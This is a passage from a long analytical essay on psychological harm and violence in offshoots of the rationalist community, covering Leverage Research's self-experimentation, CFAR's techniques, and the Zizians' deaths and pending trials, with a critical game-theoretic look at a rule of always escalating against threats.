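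Yudkowsky responded within days with *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, arguing that attacking one executive or company can't save anyone, because the others would carry on, and that leaders have some responsibility to ask their followers to behave. His 2008 argument was stronger in one respect, because he told readers not to commit a terrible act even if they calculated that it would work. In 2026 he relied mainly on the claim that such an act wouldn't work. Commenters on the essay soon argued about whether political violence sometimes succeeds.

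### The believers who came to no harm

Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the rationalist community, and he lived at Benton House, its first group house. He told Brennan that he used to get out of bed in the morning by thinking that the "lightcone", jargon for the entire future of the observable universe, depended on his getting up and learning to program. This grandiose motivation worked, and he now has a job as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities. Brennan credits the people around him with helping him turn his idealism into real skills. Blume says that anyone who keeps motivating themselves that way eventually burns out.

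Ben Pace described a similar experience in his reply to Salamon. At university he saw only people who cared about existential risk, and for about six months he began each meeting with a friend by listing ten or fifteen topics and trying to rank them by usefulness. For his twentieth birthday he gave his guests a half-hour slideshow on his life plan. He thinks these were transitional problems, and that the overall effect on his happiness and friendships was strongly positive.

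Blume and Pace are both recalling experiences that ended well, and Blume's dates from before 2017, when people around MIRI began to expect advanced AI sooner. Still, most believers probably have more in common with them than with Dill's followers. Leverage, Black Lotus and the Zizians together involved perhaps 70 people, by rough counts. Salamon alone had talked with several times that many people who were coming to take AI risk seriously.

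This shows that the belief isn't enough to put someone in a high-demand group, but it could still be a cause. In a town where everyone smokes, smoking can't explain why one resident gets lung cancer and a neighbour doesn't, yet it may cause nearly all the cases. Similarly, a belief that almost everyone in a community shares can't explain why one rationalist flourished at Benton House and another was harmed in Black Lotus. The explanation must be something that differed between them, such as who was in charge or whether they had anywhere else to go. The belief could still have raised the risk for all of them by making any sacrifice look small next to the possible reward.

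The comparison with smoking is too harsh in one way, because belief in extreme stakes, unlike smoking, can motivate people to get out of bed and find a programming job. It seems to make people willing to do far more than usual for whoever gives them a role. At Benton House that meant learning to drive and write code, while in Black Lotus it could mean looking after Brent Dill.

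## Did psychological self-experimentation do harm?

People who think their own failings are stopping them from saving the world have a strong reason to work on their minds. CFAR taught rationalists short exercises for this at its workshops, and friends and colleagues helped one another do it informally. Members of Leverage Research went much further, experimenting on themselves and each other for about seven years. They hoped that each improvement in their understanding of people would help them make the next one.

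Some participants say the experiments hurt them badly. But the techniques aren't the only possible cause, because the same people also worked very long hours and their trainers judged their job performance.

### What CFAR taught

CFAR's participants make a "bugs list" of things in their lives they would like to fix, then learn ways to fix them. CFAR lists more than a dozen classes in its online handbook. Some are close to ordinary planning advice, while others are more introspective, such as Focusing, in which a person attends to a vague feeling until they find words that fit it.

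Goal factoring is somewhere in between. *Goal Factoring*, the handbook's chapter on the technique, uses the example of a person deciding whether to go to a party or stay at home. A participant would write down everything that going to the party is supposed to achieve, such as seeing a friend, not offending her and meeting new people, and everything that puts them off, such as the noise and the late night. They then look for another way to get each benefit without the drawbacks, whereas most people weigh one option against the other and at best compromise by going for half an hour. Breakfast with the friend the next day might achieve the first two goals. Finally, they imagine having carried out the new plan and notice whether they still want to go to the party. If they do, they have probably left a goal off the list, perhaps one they were embarrassed to write down.

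This seems harmless for small decisions, but people also use the technique for bigger ones. Hammertime, a self-study course with a lesson on *Goal Factoring*, recommends deciding with detachment whether even the largest goals in life are worth pursuing. Someone who analyzes their marriage or career this way could do real damage if their list of goals is wrong.

CFAR was fairly open about this kind of uncertainty. Its participant handbook (CFAR 2021) gave each class an "epistemic status", a note on how confident CFAR was in the technique and where it came from. According to Brennan, CFAR mostly tested new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and kept the techniques that seemed to leave people happier and better off. One employee who arrived in 2014 remembered that there was less of this testing by then, and that most new material came out of the workshops.

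Hour-long tests are a good way to find out whether a class is useful, but they can easily miss rare harms. If a technique seriously upsets one person in fifty, a trial with twenty volunteers has only about a one-in-three chance of including anyone it upsets. Such a trial also can't show the effects of using the technique every week for years.

Informal debugging had fewer safeguards than the classes, since it had no timetable and the helper might be the person's boss. The worst debugging that Salamon admitted to at CFAR was done to its own staff, whom testing classes on outside volunteers did not protect.

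### Charts and belief reports

Geoff Anders devised Connection Theory, a theory of human belief and action, in 2008, three years before he founded Leverage. Leverage's researchers used it to explain people's actions in terms of their goals and their beliefs about how to reach them. They drew a person's goals and beliefs in a diagram called a chart.

Leverage Research's *Summary of Leverage Introspection Research* (2024) describes the procedure. Suppose a trainee often goes to professional conferences. The trainer asks what is good about that, and she says she meets people who might hire her. The trainer then asks what is good about being hired, and asks the same of each answer until she reaches something she wants for its own sake. Her answers go into white boxes, with the action at the top and the basic goal at the bottom. The trainer also asks whether she can do various things, and those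 she believes she can't do go into grey boxes. The trainer also looks for beliefs that are surprising given her evidence, for example that nobody would ever hire her for her work alone.

People don't always know what they believe, so in 2014 Leverage added belief reporting. The trainee resolves to tell the truth, then says a sentence aloud, often followed by its opposite. She supposedly believes a sentence if the words come smoothly and feel right, and doesn't if she hesitates, shrugs or feels some inner resistance.

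Leverage mainly tested a chart by seeing whether a trainer could use it to change the trainee's beliefs in a predicted way. The quickest check was to take belief reports before and after. This is close to circular, because a trainee who knows what her trainer expects may well find that the expected sentence now comes more smoothly. Leverage's researchers also looked for large, sudden and lasting changes in behaviour. These are better evidence that something happened, but weak evidence that the chart was right, since hours of close attention from a respected colleague could change someone's behaviour too.

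Brennan writes that someone who belief-reported that they didn't love their partner might end the relationship, even though they had only been irritated that day. Brennan also thinks trying to live by such a simple model of the mind could itself cause mental health problems.

### How "demons" stopped being a metaphor

Leverage's researchers soon noticed that Connection Theory didn't explain everything, and some turned to "bodywork". People who described these sessions to BayAreaHuman made them sound more like energy healing than massage, which is what the word often means. This and similar practices led the researchers to believe that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny expressions and other signals that neither person noticed. Leverage now calls the study of such effects "intention research".

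Some researchers thought they could read another person's beliefs by resting a hand on their shoulder, or even at a distance. When two readers disagreed, one would try to identify a "lens element", a concept stuck in the other's attention that was distorting the reading. Leverage Research found that readers agreed more once they had removed these elements. But two people who keep adjusting until they agree will agree even if they are wrong. Leverage also checked readings in other ways, such as comparing them with the person's chart, but the charts had the problems already described.

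According to Brennan, "demons" began as a metaphor for the mental processes that supposedly moved between people, but many researchers became convinced that the occult was a real and powerful way to manipulate the subconscious. In many of the research groups, people couldn't decide whose turn it was to buy groceries without working around somebody's belief in demons or magic. These beliefs then became mixed up in existing quarrels, and factions fought one another with occult rituals.

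A metaphor of this kind can also hide an illness. In a comment on *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, one person described an acquaintance, apparently unconnected with Leverage, who said that God was talking to him through his cereal box. The commenter suggested a psychiatrist, who agreed that the man was having a psychotic episode. A friend had seen most of the same signs but said, "oh, I thought that was a metaphor." This mistake would be very easy to make in a house where sensible people talk about demons all the time.

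Anders dissolved the project in June 2019. Leverage Research (2023) gives three causes in its history of the period: the leaders had little skill or experience in management, the teams stopped coordinating, and intention research drove people further apart while some of those doing it seemed to suffer from it. Members got one month's notice and, in some cases, a little money to help with the transition.

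### How many people did it hurt?

Zoe Curzi described substantial psychological effects from taking part in Leverage's psychology research between 2017 and 2019. Leverage accepts that she had negative experiences but disputes much of her account. It held an internal inquiry in response and estimated that three to five of about 45 people (7 to 11 per cent) had had very negative experiences. The true figure could be higher, because Leverage was investigating itself and some former members chose not to speak to it.

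Other witnesses support parts of Curzi's account. One person who spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 wrote in an October 2021 LessWrong discussion, *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research*, that much of it was true and the rest fitted what they had seen. They remembered people "working" about 80 hours a week and treating human nature as almost infinitely changeable. But they heard no talk of demons and, after a short stay, had no firm impression of the psychological effects. Their visit was also three years before the period Curzi described.

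Some people loved the place. One former employee, posting as prevlev anon, found colleagues kind, thoughtful and respectful of personal boundaries, and called the intellectual environment the best of their life. The worst part for them was hostility from effective altruists and rationalists, including hate mail. The commenter also knew of at least two former employees who had had significantly negative experiences.

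Cathleen, who ran Leverage's operations, is harder to classify. Leverage counts her among those who had very negative experiences, yet it also calls her long memoir, *In Defense of Attempting Hard Things* (2021), the most accurate account so far. In passages that a reader quoted, she says that close collaborators turned against her for reasons she never discovered, and that her trainers formed negative views of her "mental setup", which they sometimes hinted at but never explained. It is much harder to argue with someone who claims to have found a problem in your subconscious than with a colleague who thinks you are lazy or rude.

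### The technique, the hours or the trainer?

Charting alone probably wasn't the main cause of the harm. BayAreaHuman knew people outside Leverage who had done charting with a coach from its sister company, Paradigm, and said it helped them greatly. Others, who had done a lot of it inside Leverage, reported dissociation and a fragmented sense of self that they found hard to reverse. The outside clients used much the same technique, but they presumably did less of it and could go home afterwards. They could also quit if it made them feel worse, so the ones who kept going long enough to recommend it were probably those it suited.

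The timing also makes charting a less likely cause. Leverage had used charting since 2012 and belief reporting since 2014, but Leverage dates the negative experiences especially to 2018 and 2019, when intention research was under way. One commenter on Cathleen's memoir thought that people had carried out such interventions on colleagues without their consent, believing it was for the colleagues' own good. The commenter added that training to become more perceptive had made people more vulnerable, and that believing you can read minds causes trouble when you are wrong. But the organisation was also falling apart in those two years, which would have been miserable even without experiments.

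The long hours must have made things worse. Brennan describes a trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour debugging session and who couldn't sleep because her own sessions gave her panic attacks. Exhausted people are worse at noticing that an exercise is hurting them and at refusing the next one.

Refusing sessions at Leverage was difficult. It expected everyone on its payroll to have them with a trainer, who acted as both therapist and manager, and about half the members lived in a building it ran. Unlike an ordinary therapy client, a member who stopped going might be risking their job, and perhaps their home and most of their friendships too. Leverage had also looked for recruits who would persist despite outside opposition and adapt to large changes in their view of the world. These traits are useful in a researcher, but they can also lead someone to stay in a group too long.

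Power can't be the whole explanation, because the trainers suffered too. Brennan writes that in the worst groups everyone was both a victim and a perpetrator. A commenter on Cathleen's memoir said they would also be nervous about a psychology department whose professors and graduate students all lived in one big house, invented theories, tested them on each other and served as each other's therapists, however respectable the theories were.

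Members of Leverage at least knew they were signing up to be experimented on. A participant in the Pareto Fellowship, a summer programme that Leverage helped the Centre for Effective Altruism run, said it contained a good deal of the same kind of experimentation and that nobody had told the fellows in advance. Leverage says the participants reported very positive experiences, and it hired four of the 18. Both accounts could easily be true, but people should know they are in an experiment even if they end up enjoying it.

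Drugs probably mattered more at Black Lotus and in Taylor's breakdown. None of the three reasons Leverage gave for its collapse involves drugs.

### What researchers have found in other settings

The closest comparison comes from the encounter groups of the late 1960s, in which strangers met to confront one another and express their feelings. In *A Study of Encounter Group Casualties* (1971), the psychiatrist Irvin Yalom and the psychologist Morton Lieberman followed about 200 Stanford students through some 30 hours of these groups. They judged that 16 of the students, or about 8 per cent, had suffered lasting psychological harm. The risk depended a lot on the leader, and aggressive, intrusive and charismatic leaders did the most damage. Fellow members were better than the leaders at noticing who had been harmed.

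Meditation can hurt people too. Miguel Farias and colleagues reviewed 83 studies with about 6,700 participants in *Adverse events in meditation practices and meditation-based therapies* (2020). They put the overall rate of adverse events at about 8 per cent, most often anxiety or depression. The rate was about 4 per cent in experiments and 33 per cent in observational studies, which suggests that the estimate depends heavily on whom researchers study and how they ask.

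Clinical trials of psychedelics look safer. *Adverse Events in Studies of Classic Psychedelics* (2024), a review by Jared Hinkle and colleagues, found no serious adverse events among healthy participants and a rate of about 4 per cent among people who already had a psychiatric or neurological disorder. But trials usually exclude anyone with a history of psychosis and provide trained supervision. Someone who takes a psychedelic at home to fix several deep problems at once has neither the screening nor the supervision.

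Leverage's estimate of 7 to 11 per cent is close to the figures for encounter groups and meditation, but the comparison is loose, because a "very negative experience" of a job that lasted years isn't the same thing as an adverse event in a meditation study. Still, these studies help explain why several people at Leverage were harmed, without the need for demons or an unusually wicked leader. Intense psychological work hurts a minority of people even in a university study lasting 30 hours, and some at Leverage did it for years under people who were also their managers.

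### Do groups go wrong when they study themselves?

Brennan's best-known finding is that rationalist groups tend to stay healthy when they deal with the outside world, and to go wrong when they spend their time on long conversations about psychology and their own relationships. When Brennan asked interviewees about their daily lives, one person in or close to a dysfunctional group remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip was a sign that you meant to let your comrades down. Someone from a healthier group described writing LessWrong posts, helping a person immigrate and once scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok.

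Brennan argues that almost any conflict will feel profound and impossible to solve after five straight hours of talking about it. An external goal also gives a group a way to find out that it is wrong. People writing a program can check whether it runs, but they can reconcile a theory about a colleague's hidden motives with almost anything the colleague does.

The best evidence comes from comparing teams within Leverage, which shared a founder and a pool of recruits. According to Brennan's interviewees, teams with practical goals, such as the one that started the cryptocurrency Reserve, were healthier than those that held ten-hour debugging sessions. People inside Leverage recognised at the time that the debugging teams were "cultier".

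This comparison still can't show whether the inward focus or the dysfunction came first. A group whose members are already fighting will spend more time discussing its own relationships. People with more painful problems may also have preferred the psychology teams because they wanted help. And Brennan judged which groups were inward-looking and which were dysfunctional while already knowing how each group had turned out.

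Ten interviews are enough to suggest this pattern but not to establish how strong it is. Black Lotus, one of the groups Brennan covers, is an exception. It had a very concrete external task, building a camp in the desert, yet Brennan still counts it as dysfunctional. Brennan suspects that the Zizians fit the pattern. The interviewee who described the pattern most vividly, as ten friends in a house with blackout curtains and a lot of MDMA, doesn't think they do.

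CFAR looks like an exception in the other direction, because its whole purpose was to study the mind. Brennan argues that CFAR differed because it mostly worked with outsiders, for short periods, and tried to check the results. If so, the danger comes from a closed group practising on itself with no good way to tell whether the practice is working, rather than from psychology as a subject.

Brennan's advice is sensible even if the theory is only half right. Someone who avoids ten-hour conversations about their housemates' feelings, and keeps their job, home and therapy separate, gives up very little. A commenter on Cathleen's memoir who wanted more groups like Leverage suggested another remedy: such groups should also make physical products, useful software or proofs that mathematicians would accept. The commenter thought about 90 per cent of a group's effort should go into this work, with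 10 or perhaps 20 per cent left for thinking about thinking.

### What came from CFAR and what came from California

Anders devised Connection Theory, Leverage's main theory, four years before CFAR was founded, so Leverage didn't get it from CFAR. But the two organisations shared some sources. Leverage credits Eugene Gendlin, the psychotherapist who developed Focusing, as one of its larger influences, and CFAR taught Focusing. People and techniques also moved from Leverage towards the mainstream. Leverage supplied volunteer instructors for CFAR's early workshops, and someone who had attended one of Leverage's own workshops later taught belief reporting at a LessWrong weekend.

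The mainstream also criticized Connection Theory fairly harshly. According to a reader of Cathleen's memoir, Luke Muehlhauser, who once ran MIRI's predecessor, introduced the theory to LessWrong, and another user then wrote a detailed critique. Yudkowsky asked what it predicted that ordinary cognitive science didn't. Anders replied, roughly, that it made no new general predictions but allowed good predictions about a particular person once you had mapped their beliefs. Another commenter pointed out that knowing a lot about someone helps you predict them whatever theory you hold. Leverage then seems to have dropped the argument and continued its research.

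The stranger practices came from outside rationalism. Brennan notes that the Bay Area has a long tradition of groups that become obsessed with how the mind works, from the Esalen Institute, a retreat centre on the Californian coast, to circling. The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic*, an essay on Silicon Valley's turn towards the spiritual, describes Leverage's interest in energy healing and mesmerism as part of a much wider movement. By the late 2010s, rationalists who would once have dismissed such things were going to talks about Tarot. Leah Libresco Sargeant, who used to work at CFAR, said that rationalists called their cravings for such things "pica", after the disorder that makes people eat dirt, often because their diet lacks something.

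The mainstream's most plausible contribution was to make psychological self-experimentation seem acceptable. CFAR built its workshops on the idea that intelligent amateurs can find and fix the bugs in a mind without waiting for psychologists. Leverage held a more extreme version of this idea, and it now lists disdain for conventional wisdom and too much focus on psychological solutions among its mistakes. But it held this view from the start, before CFAR existed, so CFAR can at most have made the idea seem more normal to the people Leverage recruited.

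The community's belief in extreme stakes may also have contributed to the harm. BayAreaHuman worried that it leads people to tolerate arrangements they would object to anywhere else, such as a manager who is also your therapist. Rationalists had plenty of doubts about Connection Theory, but the working arrangements were probably more dangerous, and in 2021 BayAreaHuman was still meeting people who had never heard about those arrangements.

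## What do the Zizians show about descent and rejection?

The Zizians have the strongest claim of any offshoot to have rejected the mainstream, so they are the best case for arguing that a community isn't responsible for people who turn against it. But Ziz LaSota spent about three years close to the institutions she came to hate, and much of what she believed afterwards makes sense only to someone who has read the same essays she had.

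### LaSota's years near the mainstream

LaSota grew up in Alaska. On her blog, *Sinceriously*, she describes coming to the Bay Area as a committed reader of rationalist writing. At first she planned to earn money in the technology industry and give it away, a common plan among effective altruists. She took the name Ziz from a monster in *Worm*, a web serial with many rationalist fans.

Ziz attended CFAR workshops and got to know Salamon. Her post "Net Negative" recounts a discussion with Salamon about whether someone like Ziz might do more harm than good by trying to help with AI. Jessica Taylor was hearing similar warnings about her own blog post at around the same time, so the worry was normal around MIRI. The discussion also suggests that Ziz saw Salamon as an authority she could trust.

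In 2017 LaSota and a few others tried to solve the community's problem with housing costs. They brought an old tugboat, the *Caleb*, from Alaska to a harbour south of San Francisco as part of what they called the Rationalist Fleet. People working on AI safety were supposed to live cheaply on the boats, but few ever did, and the venture failed. At this point LaSota was still trying to serve the cause, in an eccentric way.

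By 2019 LaSota had turned on CFAR and MIRI. She accused CFAR of discriminating against trans women, and MIRI of paying blackmail to a former associate who had made damaging claims about it. No court or outside inquiry has upheld either accusation. Most of the evidence about these years comes from her blog, much of which she wrote after the break, so it may exaggerate her early doubts.

### The protest and the warnings

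CFAR held its alumni reunion in November 2019 at Westminster Woods, a camp north of San Francisco. LaSota and three others arrived in black robes and Guy Fawkes masks, carrying flyers that set out their complaints, and blocked the way in and out with vehicles. Children were also staying at the camp, and the county sheriff sent a SWAT team after a report of a gun. Deputies found no firearm but arrested all four on suspicion of false imprisonment and other offences. The four later sued, alleging that the authorities had mistreated them in custody.

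The protest is usually cited in the mainstream's defence, because it shows how hostile the group had become. It also shows how much the group still cared about CFAR, since people who had lost interest would not have put on robes and blocked its driveway. LaSota and her friends apparently thought CFAR's alumni were worth persuading, or at least confronting.

The police response may have made reconciliation impossible. Four people who already believed that the community would do anything to silence them had now faced armed officers over a gun that nobody found. But it's hard to blame anyone at the camp for calling the police when masked strangers were blocking the exits and children were nearby.

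Other rationalists then tried to warn people. The anonymous website about the group described LaSota's theories and the damage its author thought they had done. In 2023 Sefa Shapiro published a post on Medium, *A community warning about Ziz*, urging people to keep away from her. LaSota's companions had reported in August 2022 that she had fallen off a boat in San Francisco Bay, and her family had published an obituary, but police found her alive in Vallejo, California, three months later.

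The community did warn people about LaSota, but the warnings were most useful to those who already had friends in Berkeley to pass them on. A stranger in another state who found LaSota's blog might never see the warnings, or might take them as proof that she had frightened people who deserved it.

### The six deaths

Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, rented space on his property to several of LaSota's associates. Prosecutors say tenants attacked and badly wounded him in November 2022. Courthouse News (2025) reported that Lind drew a gun and fired, killing Emma Borhanian and wounding Alexander Leatham. Both had been among the four protesters at the CFAR reunion.

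On New Year's Eve of that year, someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko in their home in Pennsylvania. It was the thirtieth birthday of their daughter Michelle, an associate of LaSota's. The prosecutor said that Rita had texted Michelle a few hours earlier to apologise for the rift between them, and had got no answer.

Lind survived the first attack, but someone stabbed him to death outside his property on 17 January 2025. Three days later, Border Patrol agent David Maland stopped a car on a highway in northern Vermont. The shooting that followed killed Maland and one of the car's occupants, Ophelia Bauckholt, another associate of LaSota's. Two other people connected with LaSota died by suicide and are not among the six.

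None of the four victims outside the group had any known part in rationalism or AI. If the mainstream's ideas helped cause these deaths, they did so indirectly. Nobody killed an AI researcher to save the world, though someone who knew only the community's fears might have predicted that.

### Where the court cases stand

In early 2026, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, seven people were in jail in three states, all awaiting trial. Prosecutors have since added charges. Press coverage up to mid-November 2026 records no conviction for any of the six deaths.

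In California, prosecutors charged Leatham and another tenant, Suri Dao, with attempting to murder Lind. They also charged both with murdering Borhanian, whom Lind shot, on the theory that the attackers were responsible for a death their attack provoked. A third defendant, Maximilian Snyder, is charged with murdering Lind. Open Vallejo (2025) reported prosecutors' claim that Snyder was "lying in wait" and killed Lind to stop him from testifying against the former tenants. He could face the death penalty. Hopkins reported that Snyder pleaded not guilty in March 2025. All three were still awaiting trial in early 2026.

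In Vermont, Teresa Youngblut, who was driving the car, has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland and could also face the death penalty. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, reported that a late September hearing was the first in just over a year. The judge, unhappy with how slowly the government was sharing evidence, said she would supervise the process and set another hearing for 23 November. Youngblut's lawyers don't accept the official story of the shooting, and in a July filing quoted by Keays (2026), in *‘Substantial concerns’*, they saw reasons to question "the accuracy and forthrightness" of officers' accounts.

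In the newest case, Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko in June 2026 with crimes including two counts of first-degree murder over her parents' deaths, according to *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (Keays, 2026). The district attorney said that she had not acted alone, and that if she did not pull the trigger she was "certainly aligned with those who did". Zajko denies any involvement. In court filings she has suggested that her father may have killed her mother and then himself, according to paNOW's *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). She is also charged in Vermont with lying on her application to buy the gun that killed Maland.

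LaSota herself faces no murder charge. Police arrested her in western Maryland in February 2025 with Zajko and Daniel Blank, after a landowner complained about people parked in box trucks on his land. Fortune (2026) and Newsday reported that the state charged all three with trespassing, gun offences and drug offences involving LSD. Their trial was due to begin in February 2026, but the court put it off until June after Zajko fired her lawyer, briefly represented herself and hired another. The charges were still pending in late June.

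LaSota also faces a federal charge of possessing guns as a fugitive. A judge granted her lawyers' request for an evaluation of whether she was mentally fit to stand trial. Fenton reported on 12 November that LaSota would represent herself. A defendant must be competent to give up the right to a lawyer, so the court had presumably not found her unfit by then.

Although LaSota and her friends deny being a group, the three Maryland defendants asked to prepare their defence together, and a judge agreed, according to WTOP's *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026). That shows some loyalty, but co-defendants often want to cooperate even when they share no philosophy.

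The charges involve very little philosophy. Prosecutors think Lind was killed because he was a witness, a motive that doesn't depend on decision theory. The district attorney in Pennsylvania has described a family estrangement. The people who connected the deaths with the group's ideas were mostly journalists and former acquaintances. They may be right, but a jury could convict every defendant without deciding whether any of them acted on LaSota's theories.

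### Hemispheres and animals

LaSota taught that the brain's two hemispheres are in effect two people, who may differ in gender and in whether they are fundamentally good. She used "good" to mean something like caring about all conscious beings, and she thought very few people had even one good hemisphere. She and a friend experimented with ways of letting one hemisphere sleep while the other stayed awake, as dolphins do.

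This idea has a distant basis in research from the 1960s, when Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the hemispheres to treat epilepsy. Each hemisphere could sometimes respond to things the other had not seen. But the connection is intact in nearly everyone else, and the experiments provide no evidence that one hemisphere could be morally better than the other.

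The mainstream supplied a way of thinking more than the theory. CFAR taught a technique called Internal Double Crux, in which a person treats two conflicting urges as two people who can learn from each other. A student might write down a debate between the part of her that wants to exercise and the part that wants to stay in bed, using the two parts as a metaphor. LaSota seems to have taken this kind of inner division literally, as some of Leverage's researchers did with demons. She then added a moral ranking, which is the dangerous part, because someone who believes that most people are incapable of good has little reason to listen to them.

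Her view of animals was also an extreme version of one that many effective altruists hold. They think factory farming causes suffering on an enormous scale, and some work full-time on reducing it. But they generally treat it as one problem among several and will cooperate with people who eat meat. LaSota regarded eating animals as taking part in mass murder, and a person's willingness to stop as a test of whether they were good at all.

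If an animal's life counts for as much as a human's, factory farming is the greatest killing in history, and being polite about it looks like cowardice. People have reached this conclusion without rationalists, and absolutist vegans are nearly always peaceful, so the belief is weak evidence that the community is responsible. The decision theory is much stronger evidence, because LaSota could hardly have found it outside the community.

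### When refusing a threat turns into escalating

Yudkowsky's decision theory is about how to choose when other people can predict you. In his theory, you choose as if you were deciding for everyone who reasons as you do, including the version of you that other people imagined when they decided how to treat you. The usual view is that you take the act with the best consequences from now on. His theory applies naturally to threats, because whether someone threatens you depends on what they expect you to do.

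Suppose someone demands 10 from a target and threatens to do something nasty if the demand isn't met. The payoffs might look like this.

| What happens | Target | Threatener |
|---|---:|---:|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target pays | −10 | +10 |
| Threat, the target refuses, the threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, the target refuses, the threatener carries it out | −50 | −5 |
| Threat, and the target escalates to all-out violence | −1,000 | −1,000 |

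The threatener loses 5 and gains nothing by carrying out the threat, so if the target refuses, a sensible threatener will back down. He can avoid this problem by committing himself in advance, for instance by staking his reputation on following through. The target then loses 10 by paying or 50 by refusing, so it is better to pay. The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of reasoning famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

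But the target can commit first. If the threatener knows that she will never pay, he can expect to lose 5 by making a threat and carrying it out, so he leaves her alone. Under Yudkowsky's theory, she should also refuse to pay, and she can deter threats without a public vow or a contract if she is the sort of person who refuses and the people she deals with can tell.

So far this reasoning is respectable, and governments use it when they announce that they won't pay ransoms. It stops working when the person making the threat can't tell that the target will refuse, doesn't believe she will, or doesn't care what happens to him. Suppose a known payer gets a threat every year and loses 10 each time. A known refuser gets threats only from people she can't deter, with a chance of *q* each year, and they always follow through, which loses her 50. Her average yearly loss is 50*q*, so refusing is better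 than paying as long as *q* is below one in five.

Now suppose she promises to escalate, which loses her 1,000 whenever the promise fails to deter a threat, and call the chance of that *r*. Escalating beats simply refusing only if 1,000*r* is less than 50*q*, so *r* must be less than a twentieth of *q*. If she faces a 10 per cent chance of a threat each year when she refuses, the promise to escalate has to bring that below half of one per cent. It may frighten off someone who was willing to lose 5 but not 1,000. It won't deter a threatener who never understood her policy or thinks she is bluffing. If all of them are like that, *r* is still 10 per cent and she loses 100 a year on average, ten times what paying would have cost.

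Under the standard accounts of commitment, a person should therefore calculate when to refuse and when to give in, and should threaten mutual ruin only when she is almost certain she will never have to carry it out. LaSota's rule, as people who have studied her writing usually summarise it, replaces this calculation with never surrendering and always escalating, because giving in once means being someone who gives in every time.

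Her followers could answer these sums by saying that once a threat has arrived, it's too late to reconsider, since a policy that bends under pressure was never a policy and so never deterred anyone. This is a fair point about not making exceptions on the spot. But people should choose the policy beforehand, and when they do, they should still count the cases in which it will fail. LaSota's rule is sensible only if *r* is practically zero, as it might be among perfect predictors, but landlords and police officers can't perfectly predict what her followers will do.

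The rule fails even worse when two people follow it. If each has decided never to back down and expects the other to give way, they end up in the bottom row of the table. Rationalists who work on decision theory have worried about this for years. They call it "commitment races" and treat it as an unsolved problem with the approach.

An earlier mistake is to misjudge what counts as a threat. The threatener in the example would rather not carry out his threat, but a landlord who evicts a tenant for not paying rent gets his property back and can let it to somebody else. If eviction is worth 20 to him, no commitment by the tenant to refuse will deter him, so treating him as a blackmailer misapplies the theory. No court has established that Lind's tenants reasoned this way, and they may have just been angry or frightened. But a rule of always escalating is most dangerous when the people following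 it see ordinary demands as attacks, and LaSota's blog taught readers to see a great deal of coercion around them.

### Rejecting the people and keeping the premises

Defenders of the mainstream have a good case here. CFAR shut LaSota out well before anyone died, and community members wrote public warnings. Her moral ranking of brain hemispheres was her own idea, and so was the step from refusing threats to always escalating. Yudkowsky's ethical injunctions forbid what her associates are accused of. If Scott Alexander is right that the group descends from Vassar's circle, even its distrust of MIRI came partly from that circle.

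They can add that the police had far more power to stop the group than any rationalist did. Officers questioned Michelle Zajko in Vermont soon after her parents died. A few weeks later, police briefly held her at a Pennsylvania hotel and released her without charge. The authorities charged LaSota, who was staying at the same hotel, with disorderly conduct and obstructing the investigation, but she was free again by the time of the 2025 killings. It's a lot to expect the organisers of a reasoning workshop to stop a group that the police of several states did not.

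All of this bears more on what the mainstream could have done by 2019 or later than on where the group came from. Splinter groups often keep their parent's premises and accuse it of lacking the courage to act on them. The Weather Underground, which set off bombs in the United States in the 1970s, grew out of Students for a Democratic Society, a much larger and mostly peaceful student movement. Its founders despised the moderates they left behind because the moderates agreed that the Vietnam War was an atrocity but went on organising marches.

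LaSota's accusation about blackmail follows this pattern closely. An ordinary critic who thought MIRI had paid someone off might complain about wasted donations or whatever the payment was meant to hide. LaSota also saw it as a betrayal of MIRI's own decision theory, under which people should not give in to blackmail, and only someone who accepts the theory can make that complaint. If anything, her contempt for the people who wrote the theory is a sign of how seriously she took it.

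Snyder is another example. In early 2025, while in jail, he dictated a long open letter to Yudkowsky and gave it to the *San Francisco Chronicle*. It was largely an appeal about the treatment of animals. Yudkowsky has long doubted that animals such as chickens and pigs are conscious, and he does not appear to have answered Snyder's argument in public. Snyder was facing a possible death sentence and could have written to anybody, but he seems to have thought the founder of the rationalist community was the person to convince.

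So the rejection defence confuses two kinds of rejection. LaSota and her associates rejected the mainstream's leaders and its rules about violence, but not its decision theory, its admiration for people who act on strange conclusions, or the idea that a few unusually clear-sighted people may have to put the world right. To show that the group didn't descend from the mainstream, a defender has to address those ideas, and pointing to the quarrel with MIRI doesn't do that.

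Even so, descent isn't the same as causation. Thousands of people have read about Yudkowsky's decision theory, and almost none of them have become violent. LaSota had to misread it, or at least remove its safeguards, to justify violence with it. Without it, she might have found another argument for never backing down, as people did for centuries in the name of honour. The theory probably mattered more for her followers than for her. A demand to fight to the death is easier to accept as a theorem than as an angry friend's idea, especially for clever people who have learned to be proud of accepting theorems they dislike.

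### What a reader of the blog can tell us

Snyder doesn't fit the usual picture of a cult member. He was 22, had studied computer science at Oxford, and had won a prize in a 2023 AI alignment research contest. No one has shown that he had much contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. But he knew Youngblut from school in Seattle, and the two applied for a marriage licence in November 2024.

If that is the whole story, and if he did what prosecutors allege, most explanations of high-demand groups don't fit his case. Nobody has shown that LaSota controlled where he lived, broke him down in ten-hour conversations or kept him away from outsiders. Banning her from every event in Berkeley would have made no difference to him. Her ideas would have to have been the main influence on him, with some further influence from people his own age who shared them.

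The writing probably isn't the full explanation. People who have only read a blog don't usually kill a stranger on the other side of the argument, and prosecutors give a practical motive, which is that killing Lind would have helped Leatham and Dao. Anyone who killed him for that reason had somehow come to care about two defendants in a local criminal case. That suggests personal ties of some kind, whether through Youngblut or someone else, and the trial may reveal them. Until then, Snyder's case is weak evidence that writing alone can turn a reader into a killer.

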